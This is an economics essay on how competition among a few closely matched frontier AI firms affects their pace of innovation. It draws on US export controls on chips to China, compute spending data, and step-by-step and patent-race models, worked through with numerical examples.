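# Neck-and-neck competition and the pace of innovation among a few frontier AI firms

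## The question and the terms needed to answer it

Economists have long argued about whether competition speeds up or slows down innovation. Griffith and Van Reenen (2021), in *Product Market Competition, Creative Destruction and Innovation*, call this one of the longest standing questions in social science and find theoretical arguments on both sides. The question matters for artificial intelligence because so few companies build the most capable models. A frontier AI firm is a company that develops models at or near the highest capability available at the time. Only a handful of companies qualify in late 2026, most of them American, and several are neck-and-neck, meaning that their technology is at the same or nearly the same level. Chinese developers are some months behind, which makes them distant rivals, meaning developers that are clearly behind the leaders but still advancing.

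Suppose three American firms have about equally good models, and a Chinese developer's best model matches what they were selling eight months ago. The Chinese developer trains its models on American chips, which it can no longer get after Washington tightens its export rules. How do the three American firms respond? They might slow down because no one is catching up with them. They might continue at the same pace because they were only ever responding to each other. Or they might speed up if the customers the Chinese developer can no longer serve are valuable enough to compete for.

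Suppose instead that the number of leaders falls, because two of the American firms merge or one runs out of money, until one or two firms do most of the leading research. This is a concentrated frontier, and the question is whether it would move faster or slower than a frontier with three or four firms.

People often treat these two questions as one, but the answer to one may not apply to the other. Whether American firms hurry because of China depends on what happens when a follower drops away and the leaders stay as they are, while whether a merger of laboratories would slow development depends on what happens when there are fewer leaders.

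### What a frontier firm does with its chips

"Compute" is the industry's word for computing capacity, which mostly means specialised chips in very large data centres. Frontier firms use compute for research, in which staff test ideas on models of various sizes. They also use it for training, the long computation that turns the ideas that worked into a finished model. Serving customers, known as inference, requires compute too, because every answer takes chip time.

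Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent around $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, and that only about a tenth of this paid for the final training runs of the models it released. The rest went on experiments, generating artificial training data and other research. Serving customers cost OpenAI a further $1.8 billion that year, according to press reports collected by the research group Epoch AI. By 2025, OpenAI's compute was split roughly evenly between R&D and serving, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

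The same Epoch AI estimates put OpenAI at the equivalent of about 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2025, Google DeepMind at 1.6 million and Anthropic at 1.2 million. The ranges are wide (DeepMind's runs from 1 million to 2.5 million), so ranking OpenAI above DeepMind is close to a guess. OpenAI's total had grown about seventeenfold in two years.

All this is expensive. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, reviewed the prospectus for Anthropic's public share offering. Compute was Anthropic's largest operating expense, at $5.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 against revenue of $11.6 billion, and the company had committed at least $542 billion to future compute and infrastructure.

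To a large extent the same chips can do any of the three jobs, so a firm that runs short can choose to run fewer experiments, train a smaller model, or turn customers away. Turning customers away protects research for a while, but customers also provide much of the money for the next round of chips.

### How export controls slow a developer down

The United States bans sales of its most advanced AI chips to China, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). Controls on less advanced chips vary in strictness. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), a rule from the Commerce Department's export licensing arm, the Bureau of Industry and Security, took effect in January. It moved Nvidia's H200 and chips of similar or lower performance from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. Among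 other conditions, a chip's total shipments to China and Macau may not exceed half of what American customers have received, and exporters must certify that the sales will not delay American orders.

Sellers got approval to export some chips to Chinese companies this way, though far fewer than they had hoped to ship. According to Deccan Chronicle's *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026), companies asked to export 3.4 million chips between December 2025 and May 2026, and the Commerce Department approved 879,000, about a quarter, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. The records are labeled "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026), so these figures don't show how many chips were delivered.

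A developer that cannot buy chips can try to rent them. Until recently, a Chinese company could remotely use American chips in, for example, a Malaysian data centre. The Bureau issued a rule against this on November 16, 2026. Overseas data centres that serve companies from China and certain other countries must now identify their end users, and chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil need additional licences. The rule's stated purpose, quoted in CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026), is to undermine the ability of companies based in the listed countries to train advanced models on American chips.

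The remaining route is to use Chinese chips, chiefly Huawei's Ascend line. ARY News' *China's DeepSeek to make permanent 75% price cut on flagship V4‑Pro* reports that the ban on Nvidia's best chips has helped Huawei's sales, but separate curbs on chipmaking equipment have limited how many Ascend chips it can make.

The chip shortage means the developer can run fewer experiments at once, so it finds out later which ideas still work at large scale. Its final training run must be smaller or take longer. It can also serve fewer people, so it earns less.

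Research might suffer less than a count of chips would suggest, because a follower can skip experiments that the leaders have already run. According to Denain and Wu, the follower can read publications and hear rumours, train on text that frontier models generated, study how those models behave, or merely learn that something is possible. Economists call it a spillover when knowledge reaches a rival that didn't pay for the research. If spillovers matter a lot, followers should use a larger share of their R&D compute for final training runs and a smaller share for exploration. Denain and Wu checked this against two Chinese companies that had published their accounts. MiniMax fits the prediction, with 22.6% going to final runs compared with OpenAI's 9.6%, but Z.ai's 12.3% is much closer to OpenAI's share. Denain and Wu leave the question open because they have data on only three companies and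 the error bars are wide.

### What "more competition" can mean

Someone who says that losing the Chinese developer would make the AI industry less competitive could mean that there would be fewer firms, that the remaining firms would compete less hard for the same customers and so keep prices higher, or that the firms would be less evenly matched in technology. These changes often happen together, which is why people use one word for all three, but they don't always.

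Griffith and Van Reenen warn that the number of firms in a market, its concentration and the margins firms earn are themselves results, mainly of how readily buyers will swap one product for another and how hard it is for a newcomer to enter. In a standard model they describe, when buyers come to see the products as more alike, margins fall for any given number of firms, and the market can then support fewer firms.

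In a hypothetical market, buyers spend $100 billion a year on AI models, and each firm must spend $10 billion a year to stay in business. At first buyers find the models quite different and are slow to switch, so firms keep 40 cents of every dollar before paying that cost. That makes $40 billion, enough to support four firms. Then switching becomes easy and the 40 cents shrinks to 20, which leaves $20 billion, so two firms have to leave. Competition has halved if it is judged by the number of firms, but judged by margins it has become fiercer, and that is why the two firms left.

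How close the firms are in technology is a separate question. If the two firms that left were a year behind and the two survivors are level with each other, the industry is now neck-and-neck. If a leader and a laggard survive, the industry is less closely matched than it was. The number of firms and their margins would not show which of these had happened.

The actual AI industry is similarly untidy. OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets* counts 9 developers of language models in January 2024 and 47 in April 2026, while prices adjusted for quality fell by nearly 80%. The number of developers offering the best performance at some given price rose from 2 to 8 over three years. These eight are not necessarily frontier AI firms, because a cheap, middling model can qualify if nobody sells a better one at the same price. The markets that supply AI developers are much more concentrated. In 2023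 Nvidia had 90% of the market for the graphics chips that AI runs on, and three companies had 74% of the cloud market.

If the Chinese developer disappears, the number of firms drops by one. The remaining firms are more evenly matched on average, because the one that lagged has gone. The effect on competition for customers depends on how much business the developer was taking, and a firm that is far behind in technology can still compete strongly on price. When DeepSeek, a Chinese developer based in Hangzhou, released its V4-Pro model in April 2026, it charged $3.48 for a million tokens of output (a token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one). Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI charged $30 for the same amount and Anthropic charged $25. So one firm's exit can reduce competition as measured by the number of firms, increase it as measured by how evenly matched they are in technology,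 and affect competition for customers by a little or a lot.

### What "faster" can mean

Speed, too, can mean three different things. Research intensity is the effort that one firm puts into advancing its technology. The industry innovation rate is the pace at which the industry as a whole advances. The third meaning is the date on which a particular capability arrives, such as the ability to do the work of a good AI researcher without help.

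Research intensity is the easiest of these to observe from outside, at least roughly, because it shows up as spending. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's spending on R&D compute was about $5 billion in 2024 and was projected to reach $9 billion in 2025. That is a large increase in effort, but R&D spending is an input and doesn't measure how much the models improved, a distinction Griffith and Van Reenen also draw. Other industries usually measure output by patents, counts of innovations and productivity, all of which have faults. A patent can be worth billions or hardly anything, and productivity growth at most firms reflects the spread of existing technology more than anything new to the world.

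Effort per firm can go up while total effort goes down. Suppose four firms each spend $10 billion a year on research. One leaves, and the other three respond by spending $12 billion each. Each remaining firm now spends 20% more, but the industry's total has dropped from $40 billion to $36 billion. This doesn't necessarily mean the industry will advance more slowly. It loses very little if the departed firm was running the same experiments as the others, but if that firm was publishing ideas the other three built on, the loss could be larger than its share of the spending.

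A capability can also arrive sooner when the industry's average pace is lower, because its arrival date depends only on the first firm to reach it. If two firms each advance 10 steps a year and the capability is 24 steps away, it arrives after 2.4 years. If one firm instead advances 12 steps a year and the other only 4, the average falls from 10 to 8, but the capability arrives after 2 years. An economist interested in growth might prefer the first case because the average pace is higher. Someone who wants safety research finished before the capability exists would also prefer it, because it leaves about five more months.

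A model's "arrival" can mean when it first runs inside the firm, when the firm sells access to it, or when the price falls to what most customers will pay. The first may precede the second by months, and the third may come much later. Less competition for customers might delay the sale without delaying the model's development.

### Removing a rival by degrees

Export controls restrict China's part in the contest by degrees, though talk of "removing" China suggests all or nothing. In 2026 American officials loosened the controls with the January rule, which allowed more chip exports, and tightened them with the November rule, which barred some chip rentals.

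The mildest result is delay: the Chinese developer continues as before, but the gap grows from eight months to fourteen. A second possibility is a smaller market share, where the developer still builds good models but lacks the chips to serve them to many people. The most extreme result is exit, where it stops training advanced models altogether.

DeepSeek's pricing in 2026 looks like a case of limited serving capacity. When it launched V4, the company blamed a shortage of high-end compute for the Pro version's limited availability and for its price, which was up to 12 times that of the smaller Flash version. It expected Pro to become much cheaper once Huawei's new chips arrived in quantity. In May it made a 75% price cut permanent. Fortune (2026) reported that in August DeepSeek raised the price from $0.87 per million tokens to $3.96 at busy hours and half that at quiet ones, in order "to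 allocate resources more reasonably". Strong demand could explain some of that increase, and the new price was still far below Anthropic's $50 for its best model. But the higher price at peak times suggests that DeepSeek was rationing capacity, although nothing in this episode stopped it from building models.

These outcomes affect the American firms differently. A delay widens the technological gap, but the rival may keep its customers. If the rival loses market share, the American firms can win those customers, while the rival's research continues and the leaders can still learn from it. If the rival exits, its research ends and so does that learning. Expectations also matter, because a rival that everyone expects back in two years, running on Huawei chips, has not left the market as completely as a bankrupt one.

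No government has removed a distant rival from the AI industry cleanly enough to show how the leaders would respond, so the evidence is indirect. Mathematical models can change one kind of competition while holding the others fixed, which never happens in real markets, but their results depend on the modeller's assumptions. In a laboratory experiment, the researcher can remove a player from the game completely, though the players are volunteers and the prizes are small. Studies of other industries cover real firms with real money at stake, but a margin or a patent count can mix together several of the meanings above. The AI industry's own record covers the right firms, but it is short, and new chips, models and rules tend to arrive in the same few months, which makes their effects hard to separate.

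## The model in which closely matched firms innovate to escape competition

Two early economic arguments about how competition affects innovation reach opposite conclusions. Joseph Schumpeter argued in the 1940s that firms pay for research because a successful innovator earns high profits for a while, so competition that eliminates those profits also removes the reason to do the research. Kenneth Arrow pointed out in 1962 that a firm should consider how much an innovation would change its profit. A monopolist that innovates replaces one high profit with another, which economists call the replacement effect, while a firm in a fiercely competitive market earns almost no profit to begin with and so has more to gain.

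In *Competition and Innovation* (2005), Aghion, Bloom and colleagues combined both arguments in one model, where Arrow's applies to firms that are level with their rivals and Schumpeter's to firms that are behind. They built the model to explain why patenting by British companies first rose and then fell as competition increased, a pattern economists call an inverted U. Philippe Aghion and his co-author Peter Howitt shared half of the 2025 Nobel prize in economics for their wider theory of growth through creative destruction, in which new technologies displace old ones.

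### Two firms, at most one step apart

Each industry in the model has two firms that sell identical products. Customers' total spending on them is fixed at 1, so a profit of 0.5 is half of all spending. Each innovation cuts a firm's production cost by a fixed proportion.

At any moment, the two firms are either level or one step apart. If the leader takes another step, the laggard automatically learns the leader's previous technology, so the gap is still one step. A leader therefore gains nothing from further research and does none.

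A leader charges the laggard's production cost and wins all the customers, so the laggard earns nothing. The leader keeps the difference between that price and its own lower cost as profit, π₁. If a step halves production costs, half of the leader's revenue is profit and π₁ is 0.5.

Level firms earn something in between, depending on how well they collude. If they collude perfectly, they charge as much as a leader would and split the leader's profit, and if they can't collude at all, they undercut each other until neither makes a profit. Aghion and colleagues write a level firm's profit as επ₁, where ε runs from 0 to ½, and measure competition by Δ = 1 − ε. Δ is therefore 0.5 under perfect collusion and 1 under all-out price competition. A level firm that gets ahead raises its profit from επ₁ to π₁, a gain of Δπ₁.

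Each firm chooses its research intensity, n, the rate at which it innovates. If the unit of time is a year, an n of 0.5 means one innovation every two years on average, though the timing is random. Research at rate n costs n²/2, so doubling the rate quadruples the cost. The laggard also copies the leader at rate h, even if it spends nothing on research. With h at 0.2, copying alone would close the gap in five years on average.

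### What each position is worth

A firm's effort depends on how much better off the next step would make it. To work this out, the model assigns a value to each position: V₁ to leading, V₀ to being level and V₋₁ to being behind. With r as the interest rate, the values satisfy three equations:

- Leader: rV₁ = π₁ − (n₋₁ + h)(V₁ − V₀)
- Level firm: rV₀ = επ₁ + n₀(V₁ − V₀) − n₀(V₀ − V₋₁) − n₀²/2
- Laggard: rV₋₁ = (n₋₁ + h)(V₀ − V₋₁) − n₋₁²/2

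The left side of each equation is the return that an investor would want from owning a firm in that position, and the right side is what the firm yields. A leader collects its profit but may lose its lead at any time, because the laggard catches up through research and copying at a combined rate of n₋₁ + h. A level firm collects a smaller profit and pays for research. Either it or its rival, which works at the same rate, might get ahead. A laggard earns no profit and pays for research in the hope of drawing level.

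A firm increases its research until the marginal cost of innovating faster equals the value of the step it is trying to make. Innovating at rate n costs n²/2, so the marginal cost is n. A level firm therefore chooses n₀ = V₁ − V₀, and a laggard chooses n₋₁ = V₀ − V₋₁.

The solution is simplest when r is zero, meaning that firms value future profits as much as present ones. (Aghion and colleagues checked by simulation that their results also hold at positive interest rates.) Subtracting the level firm's equation from the leader's then gives n₀²/2 + hn₀ = Δπ₁. The laggard's research drops out of this equation. A leader risks losing its lead to the laggard's research, and a level firm risks falling behind its rival, and these two expected losses turn out to be the same size. Solving for n₀ gives the level firm's research intensity:

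n₀ = √(h² + 2Δπ₁) − h

Subtracting the laggard's equation from the level firm's gives the laggard's:

n₋₁ = √(h² + n₀² + 2π₁) − h − n₀

### Why level firms speed up and laggards slow down

Level firms do more research as competition gets stronger, which is called the escape-competition effect. In the formula for n₀, competition appears only through Δπ₁, the profit gained by getting ahead. Stronger price competition lowers a firm's profit while it is level but doesn't change a leader's profit, so the gain from getting ahead grows.

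Competition has the opposite effect on a laggard, lowering n₋₁. This is the Schumpeterian effect. The laggard already earns nothing, so competition can't reduce its current profit, but it makes catching up less attractive, because the laggard would earn less once level and would face a rival working harder to pull ahead. Even when Δ is 1 and drawing level brings no immediate profit, n₋₁ stays above zero, because a laggard has to draw level before it can take the lead.

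The industry innovation rate depends on both effects and on how much time the industry spends in each of the two states, which alternate. Two level firms, each innovating at rate n₀, stay level for 1/(2n₀) years on average before one gets ahead. The laggard then takes 1/(n₋₁ + h) years on average to catch up, and the cycle starts again. Each cycle contains two innovations, one that creates a lead and one that closes it, so the industry rate is two divided by the average length of the cycle.

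Stronger competition shortens the periods when firms are level and lengthens those when a clear leader faces a discouraged laggard. Because of this composition effect, average innovation can rise and then fall as competition increases. When competition is weak, firms stay level for a long time because they have little reason to get ahead, so more competition increases innovation a lot. When competition is already strong, the industry spends most of the cycle waiting for the laggard to catch up, and more competition discourages the laggard.

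The cycle is shortest, and the industry's innovation rate highest, when n₀ = √((h² + 2π₁)/3). At that point the laggard catches up at the same rate as each level firm innovates, and the firms are level a third of the time.

In this model, the two firms are level less often when competition is fiercer. Aghion and colleagues prove that the average gap between the firms grows as competition increases. It would therefore be a mistake to take two firms running level as a sign of fierce competition.

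### An example with numbers

Suppose that each step halves costs, so π₁ is 0.5, and that h is 0.2. The table shows what happens as collusion between the firms falls from perfect to none, with the peak in the middle column.

| | Δ = 0.5 | Δ = 0.58 | Δ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research intensity of each level firm | 0.535 | 0.589 | 0.820 |
| Research intensity of the laggard | 0.417 | 0.389 | 0.289 |
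| Laggard's catch-up rate, with copying | 0.617 | 0.589 | 0.489 |
| Share of time the firms are level | 37% | 33% | 23% |
| Industry innovation rate | 0.782 | 0.785 | 0.753 |

Each level firm's research intensity rises by 53% between the first column and the last, and its research spending more than doubles because each increase in intensity costs more than the last. But the industry's long-run average innovation rate rises by less than half a percent and then falls by about 4%, so the inverted U is nearly flat in this example.

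Under perfect collusion, the firms stay level for about 11 months at a time, and the laggard then needs about 19 months to catch up. Without collusion, they stay level for about 7 months and the laggard needs about 25. The whole cycle is only about a month longer without collusion.

The industry rate also includes the steps a laggard takes to catch up, which don't improve the best technology available. Each lead closes before another opens, so the frontier advances at half the industry rate, or about 0.39 steps a year with perfect collusion and 0.38 with none.

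The long-run average is the wrong measure, though, for predicting when a particular capability will arrive if the firms are level today. If the capability is one step away, the average wait is 11 months with perfect collusion and 7 months with fierce competition. If it is two steps away, the industry has to pass through two level periods with one catch-up period between them. The fiercely competitive industry still gets there first, after an average of 3.3 years compared with 3.5, and it loses its advantage only at the fifth step.

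### What copying does

The shape of the curve depends heavily on h, the copying rate. This table keeps π₁ at 0.5 and changes only h.

| Copying rate h | Level firm's intensity at Δ = 1 | Industry rate at Δ = 0.5 | Industry rate at Δ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 0.758 | 0.686 |
| 0.2 | 0.820 | 0.782 | 0.753 |
| 0.6 | 0.566 | 0.752 | 0.888 |
| 1 | 0.414 | 0.655 | 0.930 |
| 5 | 0.099 | 0.195 | 0.381 |

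With no copying, more competition always slows the industry's average pace of innovation. Gilbert, Riis and Riis (2017) point out in *Stepwise Innovation by an Oligopoly* that the inverted-U relationship between competition and innovation therefore depends on an assumption about spillovers. With π₁ at 0.5, it appears only when h, the ease of copying, is between about 0.14 and 0.47. Below that range more competition always lowers the average pace, and above it more competition always raises it. When copying is easy, the laggard soon catches up whether or not it does much research, so discouraging its research does little to slow the industry.

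A higher copying rate, h, has two opposing effects. Level firms have nothing to copy from each other, but they do less research because any lead they win will be shorter. Laggards, however, draw level sooner, and in this model only level firms move the frontier. In the last column, the second effect is stronger until h reaches about 1. At h = 5, a lead lasts about ten weeks, and firms make little effort to win one.

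In AI, h would stand for the spillovers that reach a follower. The table implies that if frontier AI firms stopped these spillovers, they would race harder whenever they were level, but would be level less often. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) uses a different model, which includes the extreme case where every laboratory publishes its findings about capabilities immediately. The laboratories then slow down to the pace they would choose if they coordinated, which resembles the result here when h is very large.

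### Leaders that keep innovating

The model's assumption that fits AI worst is that a leader does no research. If OpenAI pulled ahead of its rivals tomorrow, nobody would expect it to stop doing research until they caught up. In the model, this assumption is why the frontier stands still whenever one firm leads, and therefore why too much competition can lower the average pace of innovation.

An earlier model, in *Competition, Imitation and Growth with Step-by-Step Innovation* (Aghion, Harris and colleagues, 2000; published in a journal in 2001), lets a leader get any number of steps ahead. It also measures competition differently, by how readily customers swap one firm's product for the other's. A laggard can still close a gap of any size with one innovation.

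In this version, leaders keep innovating. If each innovation is very small, a leader does about as much research as a level firm does. The frontier still moves about twice as fast when the firms are level, because two firms are then working on it instead of one. If innovations are larger, a leader does less research than a level firm, because it already has most of the profit it could earn. When innovations are so large that a single step gives the leader nearly all of that profit, this version is roughly the same as the one-step model.

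Competition appears more favorable to growth when the model lets leaders innovate. Aghion, Harris and colleagues fitted their model roughly to the postwar American economy, with each innovation cutting costs by about 12%, and solved it by computer for a wide range of other values. More competition nearly always raised growth. It eventually lowered growth only when innovations were very large and copying was not too easy. The researchers set those cases aside because innovations that large would not fit the American figures for growth and research spending.

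That is a good reason for an economy growing at about 2% a year, but a weak one for AI, given how fast the OECD found quality-adjusted prices falling. AI might be one of the cases they set aside. Whether it is depends on the size of a step, which is hard to observe. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) estimates that competition from other products reduces a frontier model version's market share by 2.56 log points in its first year. If these are natural logarithms, the version keeps about 8% of its initial share. Newer versions from rivals account for four fifths of the loss. A firm that stands still therefore loses most of its business quickly, which is the kind of pressure the escape-competition effect needs. But one large advance by a rival would produce the same loss as a dozen small releases, so the estimate doesn't settle how large the steps are.

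Aghion, Harris and colleagues also tried two changes to the model that seem relevant to AI. In one, catching up gets harder as the gap grows. Leaders and firms that are level with each other then do more research, because a long lead is safer, while laggards do less. Firms in an industry spend less time level, and competition lowers growth in more cases. If an AI firm that falls far behind in chips also finds it harder to catch up in technology, this variant fits AI better than the original model.

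In the other model, a leader may keep an innovation off the market so that its rival can't learn from it. This can benefit the leader, but never when its latest innovation puts it only one step ahead. So in this model a frontier AI firm with a narrow lead would have no reason to hide its best system from competitors, while one with a long lead might. If it did, an outsider who judged it by its products would underestimate how fast it was innovating.

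*Competition and Innovation* (Hashmi 2013) also removed the one-step limit, to explain why American data showed a mildly negative relation between competition and innovation when British data had shown an inverted-U. According to Griffith and Van Reenen, the relation in Hashmi's model can be positive, negative or an inverted-U, depending on how close the firms are in technology. The model can account for both countries' results if British industries were more neck-and-neck than American ones, and Hashmi found some support for this in the data.

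If that is right, more competition is more likely to speed up innovation in frontier AI, where the firms are closely matched, than in most industries. But the model is a weak guide to frontier AI, because competition can speed up or slow innovation depending on the size of the gap between firms, and nobody is sure how to measure that gap.

### Collusion, capacity and the number of firms

The 2005 model treats competition as the inability of level firms to collude. Frontier AI firms may not collude at all, but that wouldn't make Δ equal to 1. In the model, two level firms that don't collude earn nothing because their products are identical and either could serve every customer at the same unit cost. AI models differ in what they are good at, and customers who have built software around one may be slow to switch. No AI firm can serve the whole market either, because all of them are short of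 chips. A firm already turning customers away has little reason to cut its price.

Anthropic's accounts suggest that a closely matched firm can keep much of what it earns. Its revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was about twice its spending on compute, and some of that compute went to research, which is separate from profit in the model. This is hard to reconcile with a Δ of 1, but we can't tell from it whether Δ is 0.6 or 0.9, because nobody outside these firms knows what a clear leader would earn.

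The model predicts that level firms do more research as Δ rises, whatever the starting value of Δ and the value of h. The industry's average could rise or fall, so an argument that relies on the average effect needs values for Δ, h and π₁ that nobody has measured for AI.

A bigger problem is that the model always has two firms, and its formulas have no parameter for changing that number. Aghion, Harris and colleagues call the two-firm assumption strong, partly because it rules out new entrants as a source of competition. Griffith and Van Reenen suggest that the follower could stand for a group of firms. That would help if one AI firm led and several trailed, but it helps less when several firms share the lead.

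The model has only two firms, so it cannot be applied directly to the loss of a distant rival. If the firms are level, there is no laggard to remove, and if one is behind, removing it leaves a single firm, a case the model does not cover. The model can be applied only indirectly, by assuming that a Chinese developer's departure would slightly weaken or strengthen price competition among the American firms, and that they would respond as level firms do when Δ changes.

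A change in Δ is also not equivalent to a change in the number of firms. When Gilbert and colleagues extended the model to any number of firms, they found settings in which stronger price competition between two firms slowed innovation in the industry, while adding another firm sped it up.

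## What theory predicts when a distant third rival is removed

The two-firm model can't show how leaders respond when a distant rival drops out. Neither can most other step-by-step models, because they too assume a permanent duopoly, as Cavenaile, Celik and Tian (2023) point out in *Are Markups Too High?*

In the two-firm model, level firms do research for the profit they gain by getting ahead. This still helps predict what happens when there is a distant third rival. As long as nobody expects that rival to catch up, its exit changes the leaders' effort only if it changes that gain.

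### An example with three firms

This example is hypothetical and is not taken from a published model. Buyers spend a total of 1 a year on identical products. Two leaders, A and B, each have a unit cost of 1, and every innovation divides a firm's unit cost by 1.5. A distant rival, C, is two innovations behind, so its unit cost is 2.25.

Suppose A and B compete fully on price. While they are level, they undercut each other until the price is 1 and neither makes a profit. If A gets a step ahead, its cost falls to 0.67. It charges just under B's cost of 1, sells to everyone and keeps 0.33 as profit. C has no effect on either price, because a customer who leaves A always gets a better deal from B than from C. When C exits, the gain from pulling ahead is still 0.33, so A and B try as hard to innovate as before.

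Now suppose that A and B avoid a price war while they are level. They can do this without a secret agreement if each expects the other to match any price cut. But they can't charge more than 2.25, because C would then take their customers. At that price, each leader sells to half the market and earns 0.278. If A gets a step ahead, it undercuts B and earns 0.33, which is only 0.056 more.

After C exits, A and B can raise the price until buyers give up on the product altogether, say at 4. Each then earns 0.375 while level, which is more than it would earn one step ahead. The gain from pulling ahead is now −0.042, so A and B race less. (The gain reaches zero when the price limit is 3.)

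This result partly depends on the truce ending when one firm gets ahead. If A and B kept the same price and half the market each, a step would be worth 0.074 with C in the market and 0.042 without it. A step is worth less without C because buyers spend the same total at a higher price, so they buy fewer units and a lower unit cost saves less. A and B would innovate less, but they wouldn't stop. They might not stop even if a lead did end the truce, because a firm two steps ahead would earn 0.556.

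In the last case, A and B again compete fully on price, but C has its own customers, who spend another 0.2 a year and would switch to the leaders if C disappeared. That would raise spending on the leaders by 20%. Level leaders would still earn nothing, but a one-step lead would be worth 0.40 instead of 0.33, so they would do more research to get ahead. If the two-firm model's formula for level firms applies, with a copying rate of 0.2, each leader's research intensity would rise by 12%, from 0.64 to 0.72.

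| | Profit while level, with C → without C | Profit one step ahead | Gain from pulling ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders compete fully | 0 → 0 | 0.333 → 0.333 | 0.333 → 0.333 |
| Level leaders avoid a price war | 0.278 → 0.375 | 0.333 → 0.333 | 0.056 → −0.042 |
| Leaders compete fully and win C's customers | 0 → 0 | 0.333 → 0.400 | 0.333 → 0.400 |

New customers multiply the leaders' gain from pulling ahead, whether that gain is positive or negative, so they don't always make the leaders race harder. If A and B kept up their truce at a price of 4 and also won C's customers, the gain from pulling ahead would be −0.05, and they would have even less reason to race.

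### Prices and customers in the AI market

A distant rival may not limit what frontier AI firms charge. DeepSeek has charged a fraction of the American firms' prices, yet those firms still have plenty of customers, so buyers evidently don't see the products as identical. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* uses sales data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can easily switch between models. It finds that price competition explains almost none of the market share that a model version loses as it ages, and that in a typical month AI firms changed the list prices of fewer than 5% of their closed models (those whose weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, are private).

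This suggests that the leaders would not earn much more while they are neck and neck if the Chinese developer left. But the evidence is weak, because a firm could take a cheap rival into account when it sets the price of a new model and then never change that price. OpenRouter's data also leave out large companies that negotiate their own contracts.

The rival's customers also might not move to the leaders. Customers in China might choose another Chinese developer. Others use Chinese models for their open weights, which anyone can download. According to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026), some customers need open weights to train a model further on private data or run it on their own machines, but these customers are a small part of the market. They would probably look for another open model before they paid for a closed one.

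A leader that is already turning customers away for lack of chips can't serve 20% more next month without taking chips from research. It could raise its prices, or borrow against expected sales to buy more chips, but those chips would take time to arrive. The extra customers might therefore slow research at first but speed it up over several years.

### The threat of being overtaken

In the example, C never gets any closer. Real leaders might work harder because a distant rival could catch up, in which case its exit would let them relax. Economists have studied this possibility with models of races for a single prize, such as a patent.

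In some of these models, a distant rival has no influence. *The all-pay auction with complete information* (Baye, Kovenock and de Vries, 1996) analyses a contest in which the biggest spender wins and nobody gets their money back. If two contestants are equally strong and a third is weaker, the third spends nothing. The other two together spend the full value of the prize on average, whether or not the third exists. *Multi-player race* (Doğan, Karagözoğlu and colleagues, 2018) studies a race in which a player has to win several battles. Once any two players have won one battle each, all the others give up.

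Chinese AI developers have not given up, so these theories must be missing a reason to continue. The developers may continue partly because AI has no single prize, and a company can make money from a second-best model. They may also hope to overtake the leaders.

Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues (1983), in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, show why the chance of overtaking matters. In one of their models, each of two firms needs a certain number of steps to make a discovery. In each period a firm can take one step, or take two at more than twice the cost. Each firm sees its rival's progress one period late, so a follower one step behind can catch up before the leader reacts.

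If the firms are level and not too far from the finish, both go fast. If one is two or more steps behind, it quits, and the leader slows to the pace it would choose without a rival. If the gap is one step, both randomise. Suppose the prize is worth 20, a single step costs 1 and a double step costs 3. When the leader has three steps left and the follower four, the follower quits with a probability of 8/9 and otherwise goes fast. The leader goes fast with a probability of 4/7, in case the follower stays in.

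The same logic suggests that if two firms are tied for the lead, a third firm two steps behind would already have quit, so removing it would change nothing. Even a third firm only one step behind might not matter, because tied leaders near the finish are going as fast as they can. Its exit would matter most if one firm led with no other rival close behind, which isn't the case among the closely matched American firms.

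However, the number of steps a firm is behind can understate the threat it poses. In another model by Fudenberg and colleagues, firms must first make a preliminary discovery and then develop it. A less experienced firm can get lucky, make the preliminary discovery first and become the favourite, and its rival may then drop out. A Chinese developer eight months behind on current methods could be more threatening than that gap suggests if it had a good chance of finding a better method. A shortage of chips might even encourage it to look for one, but would also leave it with fewer chips for testing its ideas.

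Luck also explains why two models by Christopher Harris and John Vickers make different predictions. In *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race* (Harris and Vickers 1985), progress is predictable, and the winner often behaves as if it had no rival. Competition can affect the winner only in the first stage of the race. *Racing with Uncertainty* (Harris and Vickers 1987) adds chance. The leader then works harder than the follower, and both work harder as the gap narrows. In such a two-firm race, a chip ban that widened the gap would make both firms work less. However, *Racing with uncertainty*, a laboratory test of the 1987 model, gave only limited evidence that people behave this way.

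Grossman and Shapiro (1985), in *Dynamic R&D Competition*, explain why one firm's effort encourages another's. If a rival works harder, a firm is more likely to lose, so its current position is worth less and it gains more by winning immediately. In their two-stage race, if one firm finishes the first stage and the other drops out, reduced rivalry slows the leader down, but being closer to the prize speeds it up. In their simulations, the leader tended to speed up if interest rates were high or if research became much more expensive as its pace increased.

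A chip ban is different because it removes a rival without bringing the leaders any closer to the prize. Its only effect is to reduce rivalry, so in this kind of model the leaders slow down. A hypothetical three-firm version shows roughly how much. Suppose the prize is worth 1, the interest rate is 5%, and research at rate p costs p²/2 a year. Two level leaders choose their own rates, and a distant rival makes the discovery at a fixed rate of 0.1 a year, or once in ten years on average.

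With the rival present, each leader chooses a rate of 0.708, and the rival wins about one race in fifteen. Without it, each leader chooses 0.682, which is only 3.6% lower because the leaders still compete with each other. The average wait for the discovery rises from 7.9 months to 8.8, and more than half of that delay comes from having one fewer firm searching.

A distant rival can also threaten to enter a market that the leaders have to themselves. Griffith and Van Reenen describe an argument by Richard Gilbert and David Newbery that a monopolist may value an innovation more than a newcomer would. If the newcomer gets it, the two firms usually earn less together than the monopolist earned alone, so the monopolist has a reason to innovate first. This reason disappears when there is no newcomer to keep out. It is also weaker when several firms lead, because each would bear only part of the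 loss from a new competitor.

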